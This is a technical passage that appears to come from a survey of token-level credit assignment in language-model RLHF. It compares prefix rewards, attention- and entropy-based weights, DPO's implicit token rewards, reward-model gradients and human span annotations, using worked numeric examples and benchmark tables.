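To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train on prefixes. They cut a preferred text and a rejected text to the same length, and train the model to score the preferred text's prefix higher at every length. With enough data, the gap between two prefix scores reflects how often texts with the first prefix beat texts with the second. If summaries that name Monday beat summaries that name Friday 80% of the time, the gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The scores are close to a value function, but they average over the endings in the dataset rather than those the current policy would write.

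*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a prefix by its best possible ending. In the meeting example, "The meeting is on" would score 0.9, because the policy can still write "Monday". The increments would be 0 for "Monday" and −0.8 for "Friday", the same as those from shaping with the best policy's value function. Both papers use their scores to steer a frozen model while it writes, so their experiments don't test prefix scores as a training signal.

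### When the total is right but the signal is missing

A policy can learn nothing from token rewards even when they add up to the final score. Suppose a policy writes two tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the score equals the second token. If a method assigns the whole score to the first token and nothing to the second, the rewards add up correctly for every text, but the token that determines the score gets no reward.

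An update that counts only later rewards gives the second token a weight of 0 every time, so the policy never learns to write 1 there. The first token gets a weight of 1 half the time, regardless of its value, so its updates are pure noise. A value network trained on these rewards can't help, since it correctly predicts that no reward remains after the first token. If both tokens received the total reward, the average gradient on the second token's logit would be 0.25 in favour of 1.

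Ignoring earlier rewards is normally safe because a token can't affect a reward the policy has already received. Here, however, the reward at the first position depends on the second token. RED avoids this problem by calculating each token's reward from the text up to that token.

ABC doesn't. Its token reward is

αₜ × r(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the final score and αₜ is the share of attention that the reward model's last layer gives token t when it produces that score. Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, with the final score times the attention shares so far as the potential. But both factors come from the finished text. After "The meeting is on", this "potential" has one value if the next word is "Monday" and another if it is "Friday". The invariance proof requires one number for each prefix, so it doesn't cover this method.

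The error can reverse which choice the update favours. Suppose the right day leads to a score of 1, with 90% of the attention on the words before it, and the wrong day leads to a score of 0.5, with 20% on the words before it. The reward from the day onward is then 0.1 for the right day and 0.4 for the wrong one, so the update favours the wrong one. Chan and colleagues also offer a mixture that distributes a fraction β of the reward by attention and gives the rest at the end. With these numbers, the mixture favours the wrong day whenever β is above 0.625.

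If the attention shares depended only on position, the effect would be milder. Each token's signal would keep the right direction but shrink by the share of the reward assigned to earlier tokens. In 2024, Chan and colleagues reported faster and more stable training, including with β = 1, so the problem need not be severe in practice. Li and colleagues attribute ABC's poor results in their own tests to attention that doesn't capture what drives the score. The timing of the rewards is another possible cause.

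### The token rewards inside DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. It treats

β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

as the text's reward, up to a constant for the prompt, and widens the gap in this quantity between the preferred text and the rejected one. Here π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. As with the KL penalty, the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, so each token has an implicit reward of its own.

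Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what these token rewards mean. For the best policy under a KL penalty, π*, they show that

β log( π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ) ) = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

where V* is the value of a prefix under that policy, with the KL penalties included. The implicit reward is therefore the token's advantage under the best policy.

In the meeting example, suppose the starting model writes "Monday" with probability 0.625, and that "Monday" leads to a score of 0.9 and "Friday" to 0.1. With β = 0.5, the best policy writes "Monday" 89% of the time. The implicit rewards are +0.18 for "Monday", −0.62 for "Friday" and 0 for the words before them. The rewards for the two days differ by 0.8, exactly as much as their scores do.

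This result describes a perfectly trained model. DPO's updates give every token in the preferred text the same positive weight and every token in the rejected text the same negative weight, so any token-level credit has to emerge from many pairs, much as it does in GRPO. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO models do "some type of credit assignment", but Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *T-REG* that these token rewards often lack direct guidance.

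The rewards also shift during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranks tokens by the size of their implicit reward at different stages. The ranking gradually approaches the final one, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier stages overlap only partly with the final top 20%. In a separate run that learned an explicit credit for each token, the early and final top 20% overlapped by 33.6%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

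Zhou and colleagues supply the missing guidance by asking a language model to rewrite the text, once to make it better and once to make it worse. Each token of the original text gets the reward

σ( log( p(better) / p(worse) ) ) − 0.5

where the two probabilities are those the model gives the token under each instruction. A token twice as probable under "better" gets +0.17, and one twice as probable under "worse" gets −0.17. Adding these rewards to DPO's loss raised win rates by up to 3.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 4.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

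### Sentence shares, then token shares

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that finer credit isn't always better. People judge claims and sentences, so dividing a noisy score directly among tokens may amplify the noise. Their method divides it among sentences first:

rᵢ = R × uᵢ / Σ uⱼ

where R is the text's score and uᵢ measures sentence i's influence. To estimate the influence, they replace the sentence with several variants and relate the changes in score to the changes in meaning. A small network then gives each token a share cᵢₜ of its sentence's reward, so the token receives rᵢ × cᵢₜ. If a text scores 2, a sentence with a 60% share receives 1.2, and a word with 30% of that sentence receives 0.36.

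In the training code, these shares scale PPO's advantage for the whole text. No share can be negative, because the method replaces any influence below a small positive number with that number.

The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's answers to those from ordinary RLHF about 53% of the time and preferred the ordinary RLHF answers 36.5% of the time. Against ABC, the model won about 52% of comparisons and lost about 38%.

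Comparisons with simpler versions don't show clearly whether sentence shares or token shares matter more. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method to sentence shares alone by 19 percentage points and to token shares alone by about 7, which suggests that token shares contributed more. With a reward model as judge, the margins were about 5 and 9, which suggests the opposite. The token-only version was less stable early in training at aggressive settings, which supports the argument about noise.

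The token network learns together with the policy, and the loss as printed does little to train it to find decisive words. For a text with a positive advantage, the loss is smallest when the weight falls on tokens to which the policy already assigns a probability close to 1.

### Entropy weights that can reverse the sign

GTPO, the entropy method of Tan and colleagues, gives larger rewards to uncertain tokens in correct answers. A later version also penalizes confident tokens more in wrong answers. For a token at position t, the rewards are

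correct answer: α₁ + α₂ n H / Σ H
wrong answer: −α₁ − α₂ m (1/H) / Σ (1/H)

where H is the entropy at that position, the sums run over the other correct or wrong answers as well as this one, and n and m count the answers long enough to have a token there. The experiments used α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.1.

The method then subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, separately for correct and wrong answers. Suppose the tenth tokens of two correct answers have entropies of 0.6 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.15 and 1.05. If these were the only tokens, the average would be 1.10 and the advantages would be +1 and −1, so the method would penalize the token predicted with more confidence, even though its answer was correct. With the same entropies in two wrong answers, the rewards are −1.05 and −1.15, and the advantages are again +1 and −1.

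Read this way, the formula removes the difference between right and wrong answers and rewards uncertainty in both. The training code may average differently. The definitions also assign a reward of 0 to tokens from the other group of answers, and including two such zeros in the average for correct answers would give advantages of +1.09 and +0.91.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Top entropy" means training only on high-entropy tokens. GRPO-S, from the same paper as GTPO, uses the average entropy of a whole answer and gives every token in that answer the same advantage.

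| Model and test | GRPO | Top entropy | GTPO | GRPO-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 28.4 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| 7 billion, MATH 500 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| 32 billion, AIME 2025 | 17.7 | 23.2 | 26.9 | 25.1 |
| 32 billion, MATH 500 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 85.8 |

GTPO beat GRPO on every test, but GRPO-S did about as well without distinguishing between the tokens of an answer. So most of the gain doesn't seem to come from token-level credit.

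### Following attention to the answer

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, look for the tokens through which information passes from the question to the answer. They treat the attention that a later token k pays to an earlier token i as the capacity Wᵢₖ of a pipe between them. Much of this flow goes to tokens that have no effect on the answer, so they first calculate how much of each token's influence reaches it:

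h(i) = Σ Wᵢₖ h(k)

where the sum runs over later tokens. They then rescale each pipe to Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i), so that the shares leaving a token add up to 1. Suppose a token sends 0.3 to a comma with h = 0.5 and 0.6 to an aside with h = 0.1. The products are 0.15 and 0.06, so the comma gets 71% of the flow although it had the smaller pipe.

The 40% of tokens with the most flow get a weight of 1.5 in the GRPO update, and the rest keep a weight of 1. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests. For comparison, the researchers also gave the extra weight to random tokens and to those with the highest attention scores.

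| Model and length limit | GRPO | Random | Attention | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1,000 tokens | 37.1 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens | 44.8 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,000 tokens | 39.4 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 tokens | 50.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 52.5 |

Because random tokens brought almost no gain, the choice of tokens must matter. Accuracy is also sensitive to the weight. For the smaller model with short answers, raising the weight from 1.5 to 2 cut accuracy from 39.4% to 33.3%, and using the flow itself as the weight cut it to 28.7%.

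The high-flow tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names, while ordinary nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Giving the extra weight only to structural delimiters achieved most of the full gain, reaching 38.8%, while giving it only to content words reached 37.6%.

To check that these tokens matter, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model write its answer again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when the blocked tokens were high-flow, 29.5% when they were random and 14.9% when they were low-flow. This shows that the model stores useful information at those positions, but not that writing a different token there would have changed the outcome. For example, a full stop that grammar makes 99% certain has an advantage close to zero, even if a lot of information passes through it.

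### Asking the reward model for a direction

Hu and colleagues use the reward model's gradient, which shows how its score would respond to a small change in the text. From this they calculate a number dₜ for each token. It is positive if making the token more probable should raise the score, and negative if that should lower it. The token's advantage becomes

Ãₜ = A × T × softmaxₜ( A dₜ / τ )

where A is the advantage of the whole text, T is the number of tokens and τ controls how unequal the weights are. The softmax makes the weights positive and gives them an average of 1.

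In the group of four meeting summaries, GRPO gave every token of the "Friday" summary an advantage of −1.73. If the gradient correctly indicated that "Monday" would score 1 point more, dₜ would be about −0.68 at "Friday" and 0 elsewhere. With τ = 1, "Friday" gets a weight of 2.45 and each other token 0.76. The advantages become −4.24 for "Friday" and −1.31 for every other token, so the harmless words still get a penalty, but a smaller one than under GRPO.

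A confident mistake would receive little of the blame. If the policy wrote "Friday" 98% of the time, dₜ would be almost 0 there too, because a small update could hardly change the probability.

The team trained two model families on general instructions. The table gives win rates in percent, with their method, DATC, averaged over three runs.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
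|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The gains for the instruction-tuned Qwen model are smaller than the variation between runs. For the base version, the researchers also shuffled the weights among the tokens of each text, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO. The shuffled weights were just as unequal, so the gain depended on giving the right tokens more weight. This is the most direct evidence for token-level credit among the scaling methods. The method added only 6–9% to the computing time.

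### A good word in a bad text

Suppose a summary names the right sender but the wrong day, and its advantage is −1. A weight of 0.25 reduces the penalty on the sender's name to −0.25, but no positive weight can make it a reward. S2T-RLHF, attention flow and DATC have this limit, as does ABC, which multiplies the final score by attention shares that can't be negative. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based only on the outcome can't always separate useful reasoning from reasoning that supports a wrong answer.

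RED can give the sender's name a positive reward, but the training algorithm may still penalize it. If the right name raises the reward model's score by 0.5 and the wrong day lowers it by 1, the return at the name is −0.5. With λ = 0.95 and a value network that contributes nothing, the name's advantage is −0.1 if the day comes ten tokens later and +0.14 if it comes twenty tokens later. An accurate value network would solve the problem, but it would also make RED unnecessary.

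Zhou and colleagues' method can reinforce individual tokens in a rejected text, because its token rewards enter the loss directly and can be positive there. DPO's implicit token rewards can also be positive in a rejected text, but they only describe the trained model, since DPO's updates weight all tokens in a text equally. GTPO can reverse the sign of a token's credit, but it does so based on the policy's uncertainty rather than the token's merit.

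A wrong sign in one text does no lasting harm if other texts correct it. A weight that depends only on the prefix allows this correction, because it changes how fast the policy learns at that position but not which token it learns to prefer. A weight that depends on the chosen token and the rest of the text may prevent it. Suppose "The" and "A" are equally good and equally likely, and texts have advantages of +0.5 or −0.5. If a method gives "The" a weight of 1.5 in good texts and 1 in bad ones, its average weighted advantage is +0.125, and training steadily favours it even though it is no better than "A". The weights from attention flow and reward-model gradients both depend on later text, so neither is guaranteed to avoid this bias.

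A more basic limit of entropy is that it doesn't depend on which token the policy picks. Just before the policy names the day, the entropy is 0.66, whether the policy then writes "Monday" or "Friday". Entropy can show that a choice is open, and attention can show that later tokens use what is stored at a position, but neither shows whether the chosen token helped.

### Better or worse than what?

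Zhang's survey defines credit as a comparison. It is the average difference in reward between the token the policy wrote and an alternative:

Δ(q; ρ) = E[ R(with a) − R(with a′) ]

Here a is the actual token and a′ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution q. Both texts start from the same state and share the conditions ρ, which specify the policy that finishes them and how they are scored.

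The answer depends on both choices. "Friday" has a credit of −0.5 compared with the policy's usual mix of days, which is its advantage, and −0.8 compared with "Monday". If a different policy finished the text and always corrected a wrong day in the next sentence, the credit might be close to zero.

DATC estimates the effect of a change while holding the rest of the text fixed. If the summary reads "The meeting is on Friday, just before the weekend", replacing only "Friday" with "Monday" creates a new error. A policy that had written "Monday" would have continued differently. Entropy and attention don't compare the token with any alternative, so they don't measure credit in this sense.

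Zhang proves that sampling can measure the difference between two branches without bias if both start from the same restored state and follow the same conditions. Sampling continuations from a prefix does this, with the policy generating both the alternatives and the endings. Zhang counts value networks, reward models and ratios between policies as indirect estimates until someone checks them against such continuations or a similar intervention.

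More data may not help assign credit unless the state is restored. In Zhang's example, an agent always reads the same text, then presses button 0 or button 1 to match a hidden coin flip. In one possible world, button 1 always works and button 0 works only when the coin shows 0. In another, button 0 always works and button 1 works only when the coin shows 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 every time in both worlds, so the records of text, action and reward are identical. But pressing button 1 instead of button 0 changes the average reward by +0.5 in the first world and −0.5 in the second.

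No method that uses only those records can determine even whether the credit is positive or negative. In principle, this problem doesn't arise when a model writes a summary, because the prefix contains everything that affects how the policy continues, apart from small numerical differences. It can arise when an agent browses the web or edits files.

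## Asking people to mark the words instead

All the methods so far start from a score for the whole text and try to recover what each token contributed. In 2020 nostalgebraist asked why people shouldn't supply that information themselves. OpenAI's researchers had justified their approach by citing faults such as made-up facts, which a reader can point to. If a summary says "Paris, the capital of Canada", the reader wants "Canada" to be less probable after "Paris, the capital of". Nostalgebraist saw no need to turn that judgement into a preference between two whole summaries and then use reinforcement learning to recover the token responsible.

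A language model writes one token at a time, so any improvement has to come from better next-token probabilities. The argument for marking words assumes that the faults people care about often lie in particular tokens, and that a reader can recognize and mark them from the preceding context. If so, training can raise the probability of tokens marked good and lower that of tokens marked bad.

Nostalgebraist conceded that this doesn't determine the exact training loss, and that OpenAI's approach makes sense if people can't judge quality token by token. Nostalgebraist also answered the possible objection that readers care about the structure of a whole text, arguing that ordinary next-token training already produces well-structured writing.

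### A horizon of one token

A commenter asked whether the proposal was just OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. The horizon is the number of steps over which the algorithm has to assign credit. The commenter thought it was the length of the text in OpenAI's work and 1 in the proposal, and that nothing else needed to change.

Nostalgebraist accepted that some versions of the proposal would look like reinforcement learning with a horizon of 1, but said the rewards would have to change too. At that horizon, each token is weighted only by the reward given at that token, so with one final score, only the last token would be trained to raise the score. With marks, "Canada" gets its own reward, perhaps −1, so the short horizon works. The commenter agreed.

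The commenter had also asked whether the method would still need a model to turn people's marks into a training signal. Nostalgebraist preferred not to use a learned reward model. Without one, the policy can train only on texts that people have marked, whereas a reward model can score any number of new rollouts.

### A summary with nothing to mark

Suppose a tenant posts that the ceiling leaks and the landlord won't repair it, and asks whether to stop paying rent. The policy writes this summary: "I live on the top floor of an old building with two roommates. My ceiling started leaking in March, and the landlord has looked at it twice but hasn't fixed it. He lives abroad and rarely answers my calls." Every word of the summary is true, but it leaves out the tenant's question.

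A value function can handle this because it estimates how the summary will turn out, not whether each word is correct. Suppose a summary scores 0.9 if it includes the question and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the limit is 48 tokens, as in Stiennon et al. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

| Point in the summary | Tokens left | Chance that the question still gets in | Expected score | Change |
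|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48 | 90% | 0.84 | – |
| After the building | 34 | 85% | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| After the leak | 13 | 60% | 0.66 | −0.15 |
| After the landlord's absence | 4 | 0% | 0.30 | −0.36 |

The expected score falls as the summary uses up its allowance. The sentence about the leak belongs in the summary, but it loses 0.15 because a shorter version would have left more room. Most of the last drop would come at "He", where the text turns to another detail instead of the question, so much of the penalty belongs on a function word here. If the policy had stopped after the second sentence, with 13 tokens left, the −0.36 would have fallen on the end-of-text token.

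An exact value function would assign the blame this way. A trained network would have to learn from whole-summary scores that the question matters and that space is running out. A reader could mark the sentence about the building as wasted space, but the same sentence would do little harm in a 200-token summary.

In the thread *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Logan Zoellner complained about a similar fault in OpenAI's summary of *Frankenstein*. It retells the plot but misses the moral, about an overeager scientist meddling with powers he can't control. (Zoellner calls OpenAI's summaries extremely accurate, though this one has Mary Shelley rescuing a stranger from a sledge.)

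When a translation leaves words out, people can mark those words in the source text, as annotators did for *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023), a paper on translation errors. When a second annotator relabelled a tenth of the data, the exact-match score was 0.97. But the policy didn't write the source text, so these marks don't identify a token whose probability should change.

An overall score can capture problems that the marks miss. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) describes a scheme in which annotators mark the errors in a translation and then score the whole translation. The scheme was 32% faster than an older one in which annotators also label the type of each error, and annotators agreed more often. Ratings based on the marks alone were worse than those that also used the overall score.

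### Faults that lie between words

Some faults lie in a combination of words. Suppose a post is about a sister called Anna and a brother called Ben, and a summary could reasonably begin with either. "My sister Ben" is wrong, but "sister" and "Ben" would each be fine in other summaries, so one reader might mark "sister" and another "Ben".

The value function's estimates depend on what the policy tends to write. Suppose the policy follows "My" with "sister" or "brother" equally often, always names the brother correctly, and wrongly calls the sister "Ben" a quarter of the time. If a right name scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is 0.875 after "My" and 0.75 after "My sister". The advantages in "My sister Ben" are therefore −0.125 for "sister" and −0.75 for "Ben".

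"Sister" gets a small penalty because this policy is more likely to make a mistake after it. Once the policy learns the sister's name, that penalty disappears. A reader's mark on "sister" would stay in the dataset and keep discouraging a good opening. A mark on "Ben" would correct the mistake, but with a horizon of 1 it would not penalize "sister" for making the mistake more likely.

Tokens can also be fragments of words. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, give the example of a translation that says "a blessing in disguise" instead of the correct "a blessing in adversity". The model writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is "dis", because "guise" is the best continuation after "a blessing in dis".

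Their method, Training with Annotations, therefore penalizes the marked passage as a unit. Its loss is

−|w| log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the whole passage, the product of its tokens' probabilities, and w is the severity of the error. Suppose "dis" has a probability of 0.3 and "guise" has 0.99, so the word has a probability of 0.297. With w = 1, the loss pushes down the logit of "dis" by 0.30 and that of "guise" by only 0.004. If the same kind of loss applied to each token separately, the pushes would be 0.30 and 0.99, and the harmless fragment would get the larger one.

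A value function also puts the blame on "dis", because the expected score falls there and barely changes at "guise".

### Training directly on the marks

Zhang and colleagues' method is close to nostalgebraist's proposal, because it trains on marks without reinforcement learning or a reward model. They started with a 602-million-parameter translation model for each of two language pairs and used about 59,000 translations from other systems, in which professional translators had marked the errors. The model learns to imitate the text before the first error and to avoid the marked passages. The method ignores correct text after the first error, because the improved model should rarely produce the errors that come before it.

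For English to German, this method significantly outperformed imitating all the translations, imitating only the error-free ones, and direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same data reduced to whole-text scores. For Chinese to English, it was always among the best methods. The evaluation used two automatic metrics and didn't compare the method with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that marks make reinforcement learning unnecessary.

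In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to highlight what they liked and disliked in two long answers, give reasons, and choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than just choosing the better answer, probably because the annotators had to read both answers carefully either way.

The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they hardly agreed on exactly which passages to highlight. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that this need not mean disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and one annotator might well have endorsed another's marks. Judging by the reported totals, the highlights averaged about 80 words, much longer than the single wrong word that nostalgebraist imagined a reader selecting.

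An 8-billion-parameter model then rewrote its answers, correcting one disliked passage at a time, and was trained to prefer each version to the one before. This method can repair omissions, because an annotator can highlight a passage as incomplete and the model can add what is missing.

Four human judges compared the resulting models on 40 prompts. The model trained on the rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on choices between whole answers. Elo is a rating scale from chess, and a gap of this size means winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the gap was wide, from 4 to 247 points.

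Much of the gain seems to come from having a better answer to learn from. Training on only the original and the final rewrite gave 1612, which wasn't significantly lower than 1634. DPO also sometimes collapsed when the two texts differed in only one passage.

### Reward models for parts of a text

Researchers can also use marks to train reward models, which then score new rollouts. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) called this approach Fine-Grained RLHF. Workers read answers to factual questions and marked any part that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or unverifiable. They judged completeness for the whole answer and marked the sentences in the source passages that contained the missing information. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete, so workers often found a fault they could not mark on any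 word in the answer.

Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed about relevance on 83% of sub-sentences, about factual errors on 92% of sentences and about completeness on 85% of answers, though some of this agreement would occur by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one reward model for each of these units. They also discarded irrelevance marks that covered fewer than five words, because these usually carried little information or came from very strict workers.

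Labelling a question took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as collecting preferences. But workers marked only one answer per question, while those giving preferences compared four.

The researchers then trained policies with PPO. Human judges compared the policy trained with three reward models to one trained on preferences. They found its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they preferred it in 30.5% of cases and the other policy in 24.5%, a difference of 12 answers out of 200, which could be chance.

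The relevance and factuality rewards add up over the text and no later term cancels them, so they are not shaping in the strict sense. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long passages from its sources and its answers became 76% longer.

A second experiment gives better evidence about the effect of reward timing. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector. One version got a single reward at the end, and the other got a reward after each sentence based on how much it lowered the toxicity score. The sentence rewards add up to the overall drop in the score, so for any given prompt the two versions' total rewards differ only by a constant. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text. The two runs used different KL penalties and lambda values, so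 timing may not explain the whole difference.

Language models can also label the words. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, considered manual token labels too costly, so they had Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, label the words in suggested web searches as relevant or irrelevant. Each token took the label of the word it belonged to. A policy trained on these labels scored 50.0 for relevance, compared with 47.7 for ordinary PPO. The same Llama model judged the results, so the policy may partly have learned Llama's preferences. Relevant words earned 2 points and irrelevant ones 1, so adding even an irrelevant word raised the total, and the researchers had to reduce the rewards in overlong outputs.

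In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) learn rewards for short segments from ordinary whole-text preferences, without asking people to mark anything. They start a new segment wherever the supervised starting model's entropy exceeds 1.75, because they expect a model to be less certain at the start of a phrase than in the middle. They train the reward model to score each segment so that the preferred text gets the higher average. During PPO, they divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

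The table gives win rates in percent, with AlpacaEval corrected for length.

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi3-mini, Arena-Hard | Phi3.1-mini, AlpacaEval | Phi3.1-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.9 | 25.1 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Whole text | 27.1 | 31.3 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
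| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 22.5 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 30.4 |

Segment rewards did best in all six columns, and token rewards beat whole-text rewards in five. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap between segments and tokens to fragments such as "Brit" and "cod", whose meaning depends on later tokens that the reward model hasn't yet processed. In their examples, the token-level model gave high rewards to only some of the letters in a word.

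The segment method depends heavily on how it rescales the rewards. The reward model learns from the average over segments, but PPO maximizes the sum, so a text can score higher by having more segments with positive rewards. The researchers subtract the typical reward for each position in the text and divide by the typical spread. With three simpler approaches, including no rescaling, Phi3-mini's AlpacaEval result fell to between 17% and 20%, below the 27.1% for whole-text rewards, and its answers became longer.

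The researchers also tried taking scores from an ordinary whole-text reward model at the end of each segment. Phi3-mini trained this way scored 14.4% on AlpacaEval, lower than before training.
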